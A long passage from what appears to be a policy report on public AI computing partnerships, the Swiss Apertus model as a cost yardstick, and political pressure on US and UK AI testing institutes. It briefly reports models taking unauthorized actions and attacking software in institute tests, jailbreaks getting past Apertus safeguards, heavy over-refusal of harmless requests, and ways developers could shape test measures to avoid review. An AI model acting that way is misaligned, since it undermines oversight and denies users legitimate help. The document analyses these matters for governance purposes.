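The Energy Department chose Discovery's suppliers through a competitive process, while ORNL presented Lux as the first example of a new approach to partnerships. The new approach was faster. Lux opened about a year after the announcement, though some months late, and Discovery is due in 2028. Discovery is also a more ambitious machine with newer chips, so the contract explains only part of the difference in speed. A laboratory negotiating a partnership has less to compare the partner's terms with than it would in a competition, where several companies make offers.

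Argonne is taking a similar approach, working with Nvidia and Oracle on two machines called Equinox and Solstice. Oracle agreed to provide computing while the companies build them. Supply Chain Connect's *NVIDIA & Oracle Team Up to Build AI Supercomputer* reports that the model for Solstice includes investment and use by industry. Argonne has also named Nvidia as an anchor partner for its planned 100,000-GPU center, and expects the center to need at least $6 billion of private financing in the first 18 months.

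### Isambard-AI and dependence by layer

The UK bought a machine of similar size in a more traditional way. The government spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, which opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. HPE built it, and the University of Bristol runs it. Nvidia and HPE were paid as suppliers and did not receive half of the computing time.

This helps protect Britain in a dispute with a supplier. An American order about chips, like the one that interrupted access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, could stop Britain from buying a successor to Isambard-AI, but it could not easily remove the chips already in Bristol. UK AISI could keep using them to test open-weight models, though not closed models that a developer withheld.

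Owning the hardware does not end Britain's dependence on Nvidia. Researchers write much of their code for Nvidia's programming software, and moving it to another company's chips takes time. Chips also age quickly, so Britain will need to buy replacements from Nvidia or one of its few competitors within several years. A second machine in the British program, Dawn in Cambridge, began with Intel chips, so the government has some experience with another supplier.

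The table compares the Azure credits in the NAIRR pilot with Isambard-AI and Lux.

| Layer | Donated cloud: Azure credits | Publicly owned: Isambard-AI | Joint laboratory machine: Lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Microsoft controls them; Nvidia makes many of them | Public property, made by Nvidia | Made by AMD; legal owner unclear |
| Data center | Microsoft's | University of Bristol's | Oak Ridge's |
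| Software | Microsoft's cloud tools | Nvidia's programming tools and open-source software | AMD's programming tools and open-source software |
| Models | Microsoft's offerings, or open ones that users bring | Open models, or ones that users train | Open models, ones that users train, or partners' models |
| Staff | Microsoft runs the service; public centers help users | University staff, with support from suppliers | Laboratory staff, with support from suppliers |
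| If the company withdraws | Access ends when the credits do | The machine keeps running, but repairs and upgrades become harder | Depends on contract terms that are not public |

Every machine in the table depends on the very few companies that design processors capable of training large models. The machines differ most in who controls the building and who can switch the computers off. A government that owns its machine can also use it to train a public model, as the Swiss did with Apertus.

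The EU's planned AI gigafactories would be closer to Lux than to Isambard-AI. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five sites, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, as partnerships between governments and companies. Europe would have more computing on its own territory, but companies that helped pay for it would expect a share of the capacity and a say in how the sites are run.

### Does dependence on suppliers change policy?

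There is good evidence that companies affect who gets public computing and what they use it for. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their gifts to particular subjects, and AMD will use part of Lux for its own products. Executives from three cloud companies sat on the commission that recommended public-private partnerships for the NAIRR. But the commission reported years before the pilot opened, so dependence on the pilot cannot have caused the recommendation. Companies helped design the arrangement that now depends on them, which is closer to the agenda-setting that Wei and colleagues' interviewees described.

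There seems to be no documented case of a supplier using its hardware or credits to change a rule about AI, so the idea that this happens rests on inference, though a plausible one. The Energy Department's weapons scientists are valuable testers of AI models, but the department also accepts models and computing from the companies whose models CAISI tests. A laboratory director whose fusion project relies on a company's model might not want a colleague's report to delay the next version. But scientists who use a model every day may notice faults that a short test would miss.

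Nvidia clearly had influence over export policy, but no public evidence suggests that this influence came from its supercomputer partnership with Argonne, announced in late October 2025. About six weeks after the announcement, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China, which Nvidia badly wanted. But the administration had already agreed in July, before the partnership was public, to let Nvidia sell China a weaker chip, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been lobbying the president directly.

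Better evidence would be a record of an official citing a hardware deal as a reason to weaken a rule, or of a company threatening to delay a machine over such a rule. Researchers could also compare agencies with and without these partnerships to see whether their positions on the same proposal diverge after the contracts begin. That would be difficult with so few agencies, and the agencies would have to publish their advice.

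The best-documented outside pressure on NSF's research in this period came from elsewhere in the government. Starting in April 2025, NSF canceled many grants after the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, judged them too focused on diversity. According to Government Executive, the canceled work included research on detecting deepfakes. Public funding therefore does not guarantee researchers' independence, and researchers who have just lost a grant have more reason to accept computing credits from a company.

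Suppliers' bargaining power will probably grow with the size of their contributions. If Microsoft had ended its support for the NAIRR pilot, the government could have easily replaced the $20 million in credits. Replacing $6 billion of private finance at Argonne would probably require an act of Congress, and officials would know this when considering rules the investors disliked. The investors would have less leverage once the machine was running, because they could not easily move it. Their leverage would therefore depend heavily on who owned the machine and who could end the contract. Argonne was still asking for ideas about partnership and governance in August 2026. The Energy Department could reduce the risk by inviting competing offers and publishing the ownership, allocation and exit terms before it signs.

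## Publicly built models as an alternative and a yardstick

A government with its own supercomputer can use it to train a language model. In *An Alternative to Regulation*, Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) use the term "public AI" for models that public bodies fund, govern and offer to everyone. A company's service would not qualify just because its terms of service carried a government department's name. A public model could be a public service that competes with private chatbots, or it could come from a national AI agency or from library-like organizations that help people use many models.

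Despite their paper's title, Vincent and colleagues mostly treat public AI as a complement to regulation. A law can restrict what a company does with its model, but it does not give officials another model to use or teach them how to make one.

A public model makes a government harder to pressure by letting it switch suppliers. Suppose a ministry would pay up to £10 million a year for a company's assistant if it had no alternative. If a public model could do £6 million worth of that work and cost £1 million to run, it would leave the ministry £5 million better off. The company could then charge at most £5 million before the ministry did better by switching. Officials in that ministry would also have less reason to avoid offending the company when they write rules. When Anthropic cut off all its customers in June 2026, a ministry running a downloaded public model on its own computers would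 have kept working.

Building a model also teaches a government what things cost and what is feasible. Vincent and colleagues think even strict regulation of private companies is no substitute for this experience. In McCarty's terms, a regulator who can make a good guess herself does not have to accept slanted advice.

### Shleifer's rule

Utility regulators have the same difficulty with companies that know their own costs. If the regulator sets a price that covers whatever the company spends, the company has little reason to spend less. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed basing each firm's price on the costs of identical firms instead. In a simple version with n firms, the price for firm i is the average cost of all the others:

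pᵢ = (sum of the other firms' costs) / (n − 1)

Take three made-up water companies and their yearly costs per household.

| Company | Own cost | Allowed price | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £80 | (100 + 120) / 2 = £110 | +£30 |
| B | £100 | (80 + 120) / 2 = £100 | £0 |
| C | £120 | (80 + 100) / 2 = £90 | −£30 |

If C cuts its cost to £100, its price stays at £90 and its loss shrinks to £10, so it keeps the whole saving. If C claims its cost is £150, its price is still £90, and only A and B gain from the exaggeration. Shleifer concludes that each firm will cut costs as far as is efficient for society. The rule also works for firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe, so a company that pumps water to mountain villages could get a higher price. Shleifer compares the rule to Medicare, the American public insurance program, which pays hospitals according to the patient's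 diagnosis.

The rule fails if all three companies exaggerate together. This is a serious worry in AI because there are only a few frontier developers. A public producer with open accounts would make coordinated exaggeration harder.

A regulator could use the same comparison to check a developer's claim about the cost of a rule. Suppose a developer says a proposed misuse test would cost $20 million, and a public builder runs the test on its own model for $200,000 in staff time and $100,000 in computing. The developer's model costs 20 times as much to run, so a fair estimate for the developer is $200,000 in staff time plus $2 million in computing, or $2.2 million. The developer then has to explain the other $17.8 million.

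The developer may have a good explanation. The test might delay a release by three weeks, and lost sales might account for most of the total cost. A public builder that sells nothing cannot measure that loss, but the regulator now knows the dispute is about delay and can ask whether the developer could run the test earlier.

### Roosevelt's yardstick for electricity

President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to judge private electricity companies by this kind of comparison. In 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that built dams and sold power in a poor part of the South. According to Financial History (2022), Roosevelt believed that the TVA could charge less than private companies and so provide a "yardstick" for the true value of electricity.

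Early research on large cities found that public electricity suppliers charged less than private ones. Kitchens and Jaworski (2016), in *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity*, compared prices in more than 15,000 markets, which covered nearly all residential electricity use in the United States. For typical households, they found a small difference in 1935 and a negligible one in 1940. But Emmons (1993), in *Franklin D. Roosevelt, Electric Utilities, and the Power of Competition*, concluded that Roosevelt's policy of exposing utilities to direct and indirect competition worked better than the usual practice of regulating them as natural monopolies.

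Both findings could be right, because if a public yardstick works, private companies lower their prices and the gap disappears. Kitchens and Jaworski interpret their results in roughly this way. They argue that private companies held prices down because towns could take over the supply, while elections and the growth of private companies restrained the public suppliers. But the gap would also be small if ownership made no difference. Telling these explanations apart requires an estimate of what private companies would have charged without public competition, which is closer to the question Emmons asked.

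Neither study isolates the TVA. Kitchens and Jaworski cover the whole country, where most public suppliers belonged to towns, and the TVA had barely begun selling power in 1935. The TVA was also an awkward yardstick because its dams controlled floods and helped shipping as well as producing power, so its accountants had to decide how much of the dams' cost to charge to electricity customers. A public AI builder that gets free time on a shared supercomputer would have a similar problem.

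### Apertus

Switzerland's Apertus is a public model whose development is documented unusually openly. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL lead the project with the national supercomputing center, CSCS, which gave it time on the Alps supercomputer. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Apertus*. It came in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team trained both from scratch on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 GPUs at once. About 40 percent of the training data was not in English.

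The team used only openly available data and left out web pages whose owners had objected to crawling by AI companies. It applied these objections retroactively, removing even pages collected years earlier if their owners had objected by January 2025. The team also changed the training method so that the model would rarely repeat long passages word for word.

In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe the current version, which was trained further and accepts images and audio. They released the weights, many intermediate versions, the code, a list of every training dataset and the charter of values they want the model to follow. They did not release the detailed criteria for their manual tests on weapons and abuse, because those could help someone misuse a model.

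These disclosures help check claims about cost, which can greatly understate the total if they count only the final training run. The main training runs for version 1.5 took about 2 million GPU-hours, but the project's whole allocation was 9 million. The 2 million figure excludes experiments, evaluation and the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the main runs would cost $4 million and the whole allocation $18 million, before salaries.

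The larger model scores well below the best open-weight models of similar or smaller size. The table gives percentage scores from Xu and colleagues, with every model answering directly, without reasoning at length first.

| Test | Apertus 1.5 (70B) | OLMo 3.1 (32B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 56.4 | 66.0 | 84.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 32.1 | 35.3 | 72.1 |
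| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 64.0 | 79.6 | 96.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 70.3 | 86.9 | 92.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.9 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 69.8 | 61.4 | 77.8 |

Google's Gemma 4 is less than half the size of Apertus and scores higher on every test, including the one about Switzerland. The science questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI also publishes the training data for its model, OLMo, so openness alone does not explain why Apertus is behind. These comparisons do not include closed models such as GPT-6 Astra.

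Apertus does much better at a task with few paying customers. Bilingual judges rated translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of the Swiss language Romansh, without knowing which model had produced them. The small Apertus model scored 77 out of 100. EuroLLM, a larger European open model, scored 3.5, and Ministral, which is about the size of the small Apertus, scored zero. The judges were members of the team and their professional contacts, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

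### What a weaker model can measure

Regulators could use Apertus to check developers' claims, though it is unclear whether any has. The Apertus team respected website owners' objections and listed its training data for a model with 70 billion weights, which is evidence against a developer's claim that it cannot do the same. The team also filled in the European Commission's template for summarizing training data, so officials can compare a company's summary with a detailed one. Regulators cannot use Apertus to estimate how much quality a developer would lose by following the same rules, because its lower scores could also come from less computing or a less experienced team.

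A public builder's success is more informative than its failure. A company with far more money can probably do whatever a university team can, and it might succeed where the team fails. Safety training for Apertus 1.5 is an example. Xu and colleagues gave the small model harmless requests that looked like harmful ones. It refused 3.6 percent of them after the first stage of instruction training and 81.5 percent by the end, though some of the requests may have deserved a refusal. A developer could cite this result as proof that stronger safeguards block legitimate users. The result shows the problem is real, but a better team might have avoided most of it.

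Apertus is much less useful for judging the dangers of frontier models. It does barely better than guessing on graduate-level science, so testing it reveals little about whether a better model could help someone make a pathogen. Xu and colleagues also did not design it to work as an agent, so they could not have used it to learn how an agent might attack strangers' software, as Mythos 5 did in UK AISI's test.

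Catching up would also make public models riskier to release openly. Users can remove an open model's refusals, and human-written jailbreaks got past those of the small Apertus model in 31.5 percent of attempts. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the main protection against misuse is the models' limited capability. A public model as capable as Mythos Preview would lose that protection, and its builders could not responsibly publish the weights. They would probably have to give up much of the openness that makes Apertus a good yardstick.

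A weaker open model can still help regulators prepare. UK AISI does not see how companies train their best models, but anyone can examine Apertus's intermediate versions to look for when an unwanted behavior appeared. A public institute could practice on Apertus and learn which records to request from developers. But Apertus's engineers work at universities and a computing center, none of which regulate AI. Regulators will learn little from the project unless they hire some of these engineers or work alongside them.

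### Whose interests a public builder acquires

A public builder also has to comply with rules on training data, testing and release, so it may come to want light rules. Vincent and colleagues warn that a public model must be competitive or risk irrelevance, and a builder under that pressure may start making the same compromises as a company.

The Apertus team made a small compromise of this kind. In the last stage of training the 8-billion-parameter model, an AI system judged how well its answers followed the charter. The team tried both the model itself and Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the judge. Self-judging produced answers closer to the charter but lowered mathematics scores by roughly 3 percent, so the team chose Qwen. The decision was sensible engineering, and nothing suggests that the team has lobbied for weaker rules. But it shows that a public builder can give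 up some adherence to its own published principles for better test scores.

The TVA had much longer to develop interests of its own. It grew into a monopoly, and in 2019 it imposed supply contracts on its local distributors that critics considered unusually onerous. *Not Just Another Utility* (Welton, Phillips and Luke, 2025) calls the TVA's record "decidedly mixed" but finds that in some respects the TVA provides cheaper and cleaner electricity than investor-owned companies.

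Public money can also end up with the companies that public AI is supposed to balance. Vincent and colleagues expect public builders to need private innovations, and companies to contribute some methods while keeping others secret. A government that buys chips from Nvidia can still inspect everything it does with them, but if it pays a developer for a secret training method, its officials learn little, and the developer could refuse to license the method for the next version. A government could avoid this by paying only for methods that its own engineers and regulators may examine.

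### One large international laboratory

Some proposals would pool several countries' money in a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, describes these proposals as involving billions in shared infrastructure. He would prefer an independent institute, with about 14 scholars and $12 million a year, that studies companies' incentives and doesn't need access to their models.

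The large laboratory's advantage is that it might reach the frontier, which few countries could afford to do alone. Its staff would then know from experience what a frontier safety test costs and where safeguards fail.

The main argument against the laboratory is that it would concentrate power. If it were the only place allowed to train the most capable models, the governments that controlled it would have no rivals, and anyone who gained influence over its leaders would gain influence over the whole field. Shleifer's rule would also stop working, because there would be no comparable producer to check the laboratory's costs against. The danger would be much smaller if private developers could continue to train such models, because the laboratory would then be one more competitor.

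Member governments would also have to agree on what to build and who could use it. Wallsten notes that the US refused to sign the declaration at the 2025 Paris AI summit because it thought the text went too far toward regulation, while the UK refused because it thought the text did too little on governance and security. A laboratory run by governments that disagree this much might move slowly or leave the important decisions to its largest funder. If its models were too dangerous to publish, outside researchers would have to ask the laboratory for access, as they now ask OpenAI and Anthropic.

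## Who decides what is studied and what is published

A public institute can own its computers, and even its models, and still study only the dangers that a company or minister wants it to study. Companies and ministers can set this agenda before anyone drafts a rule, so outsiders often have no vote or consultation at which to object.

### Choices that come before a rule

An institute first has to choose which risks to test. For part of the federal government, President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 chose cyber risks. According to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model",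 which makes it a candidate for voluntary review before release. A model that was poor at hacking but good at explaining how to grow a pathogen could fall below that threshold. CAISI might still test it, but under a separate agreement.

The choice of measure can matter just as much. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of completing any given hacking task. If testers allow one attempt per task, it will complete about 10 percent of them. If they allow ten independent attempts and count any success, it will complete about 65 percent, because 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. If review is required for models that complete at least 50 percent of tasks, this model would be reviewed only under the second rule. Both rules are defensible, since a criminal can try again but a well-defended bank may lock the intruder out after the first failure. A developer that wanted to avoid review could argue for single attempts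 on technical grounds, and few legislators would notice that the choice determined whether the model was reviewed.

Under the June order, the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). If a developer learns of a bad result and legislators do not, the developer can fix the model or prepare its defense, but legislators cannot ask about the result.

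### CAISI from 2023 to 2026

The Biden administration announced CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. Biden's executive order on AI would have required companies to submit the results of their own safety tests before releasing new models, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, and the institute continued with its voluntary agreements.

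In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation, pro-science". A presentation by NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. Lutnick also assigned it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Companies do need a contact in government, and CAISI could hardly arrange tests without talking to them. But officials who are supposed to protect American companies from foreign rules may find it awkward to publish a finding that a foreign regulator could use against them.

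The administration also chose some of CAISI's research topics. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, it told the center to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points and to publish the results where appropriate.

CAISI's position weakened in the spring of 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns as director in April. In May the Commerce Department deleted without explanation the part of its website that described CAISI's new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

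Trump postponed an order on AI testing hours before he was due to sign it on May 21. CyberScoop reported that the draft would have given agencies 90 days to test new models. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, mentions reports that David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's former AI czar, had raised concerns. The order Trump signed on June 2 asked companies for access to new models up to 30 days before release.

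By June 9, administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on models while agencies carried out the new order. CAISI would continue testing models internally. The officials included the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources and cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some people in the administration thought the order had given CAISI's existing work to a new group.

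Three days later the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models only days before. Transformer reports that the test results had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick.

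CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned on July 20. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary, though the department gave no reason for his departure. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as CAISI's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but CAISI still had none in early November.

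Members of both parties objected to the halt in publication. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked on June 30 that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible", and more members of Congress raised the issue in August. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked Lutnick why the administration had blocked the reports. Khanna (2026) also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda in Chinese models, although the administration had assigned it that subject in its own plan.

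Despite the halt, CAISI and UK AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July. The assessment found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. An exception may have been made because the model was Chinese or because the work was done with the British.

In the autumn the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that uses Trump's preferred term for AI. On October 4 he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI and keep America in the lead. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the force answers to Trump and Wiles. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it with three other officials, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

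On November 8 the Associated Press reported that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, published by ABC News, relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

### The unpublished testing framework

The June order also required a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

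Five Democratic senators asked for the standards the same day. They also asked what role CAISI would have, whether independent experts could take part in the testing, and how officials would distinguish an isolated trick for bypassing a safeguard from a capability too dangerous to release (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

As of September 10, the White House had not published its framework for testing AI models or said when it would. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had volunteered that his company submitted Astra and found the process "productive".

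Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the test questions leaked, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and hackers might learn from them too. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish who runs the tests, how long the testers have, and what happens when a model does badly.

Secrecy also favors companies that have seen the document. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large developers had read it by September, while open-source developers had largely been left out. A large developer that knows the threshold can plan a release around it. A small company that publishes its weights cannot withdraw them, so it has more need to know the threshold in advance. This resembles the older kind of capture, in which rules protect established firms from newcomers.

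The advantage would be slight if companies could ignore a voluntary review. But the senators asked about cases in which officials might request changes to a model while raising the prospect of export controls. After what happened to Anthropic in June, a company might well treat such a request as an order.

Staff shortages could also make the government more dependent on developers. CISA, one of the agencies responsible for the tests, had lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. CAISI has experienced testers, and Transformer reports that it was expected to have a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards. Without those testers, officials would probably have to accept more of the developers' claims unchecked.

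### Losing independence to industry or to the White House

A testing center can be influenced by the companies it tests or by the politicians it answers to. The evidence that politicians influence CAISI is much stronger than the evidence that companies do.

| Event | Bearing on industry influence | Bearing on political control |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI becomes industry's point of contact, June 2025 | Gives companies a regular channel to the testers | The commerce secretary chose the role |
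| Review period falls from 90 days to 30, May–June 2026 | Companies gained, and industry concerns reportedly shaped the order | Trump made the decision |
| CAISI's reports stop, June 2026 | Weak: OpenAI had just asked for a stronger CAISI | Strong: administration officials gave the instruction |
| Framework stays unpublished, from August 2026 | Large developers know terms that smaller ones do not | The White House withheld it |
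| CAISI reports informally to the White House, autumn 2026 | Critics fear softer findings about companies | Direct, if the two former officials are right |

The shorter review period is the best evidence of industry influence. The law firm Pillsbury also says the order was reportedly edited in response to industry concerns. But Trump said he abandoned the first draft because he did not want the government to slow innovation, so he may have needed little persuading.

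The halt in publication is harder to blame on companies. Budd and Khanna both wrote about CAISI's reports on Chinese models, which compete with American ones, so the halt deprived American developers of some useful publicity. In September, UK AISI also published its finding about Astra's simulated attacks, after OpenAI had submitted the model to the American review. OpenAI may have agreed to different terms with the two governments, but the British report makes it less likely that the company alone could have kept bad news out of American reports.

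Political control can still help industry indirectly. If a presidential adviser can hold back a report, a company that wants it softened can persuade that one adviser instead of the engineers who wrote it. Critics of the new reporting arrangement fear something similar, but the Associated Press story does not describe any case in which someone changed a finding.

The same control can hurt a company that has fallen out with the president. Anthropic might have been better off in June if CAISI's test results had carried more weight than the opinions of people around Trump. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to want an independent center, especially if they expect to be out of favor one day.

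Others told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money. The events of June support the point about prominence, because CAISI had the technical results but people with better access made the decision. UK AISI benefits from having its chief technology officer advise the prime minister, but it also publishes critical reports, so Parliament and the public have some idea of what she could be telling him. CAISI would gain access just after losing much of its ability to publish.

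The argument about money is weaker. Congress sets CAISI's regular budget of $10 million. The executive branch can add a little, and Transformer puts this year's total at about $15 million, including a loan from a federal technology fund. A bill called the AI Security and Innovation Act would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law. The bill would probably protect the center better than the president's favor, which its last two directors soon lost.

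### Britain drops the word "safety"

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, presented this as a sharper focus on the most serious risks, such as help with chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, but the government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its 2023 founding plan had included testing for biased outputs and discrimination, so the institute did lose part of its agenda.

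It kept working on much of what AI researchers mean by safety. It started the Alignment Project five months later, and its 2026 reports on Mythos 5 and Astra were about models taking unauthorized actions.

The AI Now Institute objected mainly to the UK AI Security Institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, saw it as a sign that Britain was turning to the use of frontier models in defense. She warned that adversaries could extract sensitive data from such models, and that superficial tests might give the models a "clean chit" before they were ready. She wanted evaluation insulated from industry partnerships.

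Her warning points to a conflict of interest that can arise without any pressure from companies. A ministry that has planned its operations around a model will not want to hear that the model is unsafe. But completely insulating testers would also rule out joint work like UK AISI's with OpenAI's engineers. A more practical arrangement would let testers work with developers but give neither developers nor defense buyers a say in the conclusions.

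Some facts might suggest that companies wanted the change. The government announced the new name and its memorandum with Anthropic on the same day. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer tests for weapons over tests for bias, since a finding of bias could help customers or job applicants sue over an ordinary product.

Neither fact shows that company pressure led to the decision. Anthropic has campaigned for more attention to AI safety, so it is unlikely to have opposed the word "safety". Ministers also had their own motives. They wanted AI to help the economy grow, and three days earlier the American vice president, JD Vance, had attacked what he considered excessive regulation at the Paris summit. A government hoping for good relations with Washington could have chosen "security" without any company asking for it. Drafts of the announcement or records of ministers' meetings with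 developers would be better evidence than the timing.

### Who supplies the evidence that regulators use

American agencies usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments, which they must consider before finalizing it. Companies could use this process to overwhelm officials with more technical material than anyone else can provide, which some researchers call information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources cited in each comment, then compared different kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

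Businesses cited fewer sources than any other group except private individuals. Trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses, government bodies 2.2 times, civil society groups 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone let industry control what regulators know.

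That conclusion is sound within its limits, but citations are a poor measure of the information that gives AI developers their advantage. A developer can claim without citing anything that a proposed test would delay its releases, and the agency cannot check this without knowing how the developer works. Tran and colleagues also left out reports that commenters attached to their submissions, where a company might put its technical evidence. Their business category includes all kinds of companies, so it shows little about the few that build frontier models.

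Companies may also leave some of the work to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. An official who read only a company's own letter would then underestimate the resources behind it.

Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between businesses and others in how much they cited their own work, though they had expected businesses to do so more. They nonetheless write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. This is inconsistent with their figures, in which about 16 percent of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40 percent for universities. Preprints, papers that had not yet been through peer review, made up a notable 64 percent of businesses' citations to their own research.

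Supplying evidence to an agency does not necessarily change its rules. A study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite a comment mainly to show a court that they read it. However, earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

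Public comments leave a record that outsiders can study, unlike an unpublished framework discussed with companies at the White House. The halt in CAISI's reports also affects the public comment process, because anyone could cite those reports as evidence. Developers can still cite their own tests in comments, but a university that doubts those tests has no US government results to compare them with and must rely on UK AISI having tested the same model.

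## Whether a public institute takes the place of binding rules

Companies and universities can comment on a federal rule only if an agency proposes one. No American or British national law yet requires frontier developers to let the government test their models, and some critics suspect that the two countries' testing institutes are part of the reason.

### The substitution claim and its opposite

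In 2024, when the first institutes were less than a year old, Araujo and colleagues recorded the worry that voluntary ties between industry and government "may reduce the appetite for effective regulation". They gave it one sentence, attributed it to others, and offered no evidence. The effect is plausible, though, because a minister under pressure to legislate can answer that experts already test the models, and a company can offer more tests in place of a law.

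In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of very large models to guard against catastrophic harm. His veto message mentioned that the federal institute, now CAISI, was already developing guidance on national security risks. He had other reasons too, including that the bill singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law on the same subject, so the institute may have helped to delay and soften regulation but did not prevent it.

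A public institute can sometimes justify dropping a law. Suppose that AI would do 100 units of harm a year, and that a law would prevent 60 percent of whatever harm remained but impose a burden of 40 units. Without an institute, the law prevents 60 units and is worth passing. If an institute has already halved the harm to 50, the law prevents only 30, and legislators are right to drop it. But they may overrate the institute. If they believe it prevents 50 units when it really prevents 10, they will drop a law that would have prevented 54.

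The opposite claim is that an institute makes a law better and easier to pass. In the same made-up example, suppose the institute halves the harm and its staff help legislators write a law that prevents 90 percent of the rest. The law then prevents 45 units of harm, so it is again worth passing.

Legislators do need this kind of help. eWeek points out that a British testing law would have to define whether a test covers only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, passwords and permission to run programs. UK AISI's testers have watched agents misbehave in tests with internet access, so they know better than most members of Parliament what the definition should include. Araujo and colleagues also see a case for giving one agency both technical staff and regulatory powers, because its rules could be technically sounder, though companies may cooperate less readily with it.

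### OpenAI's positions, 2025 to 2026

Axios (2025) reported that in early 2025 leading AI companies went from "begging for regulation" to expressing confidence about growth and beating China. That March, in OpenAI's proposals to the White House for the AI Action Plan, Lehane (2025), who runs the company's policy work, called for a "voluntary partnership" with the federal government, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". Companies that took part would get a single "front door" to the government, classified information about threats, easier access to government contracts and protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. He gave SB 1047 as an example of such a law, and acknowledged that only Congress could override state laws.

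This comes very close to the substitution that critics feared, since companies would have swapped state rules they had to obey for federal tests they could refuse. Less than three months later, the institute became CAISI and industry's main point of contact, a role much like a front door. The resemblance doesn't show that OpenAI caused the change, because an administration that already disliked regulation could have had the same idea.

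In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned against a "patchwork of state rules". It suggested that California treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed a voluntary agreement, either the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI.

OpenAI has since changed its position considerably.

| Date | On federal testing or regulation | On state laws |
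|---|---|---|
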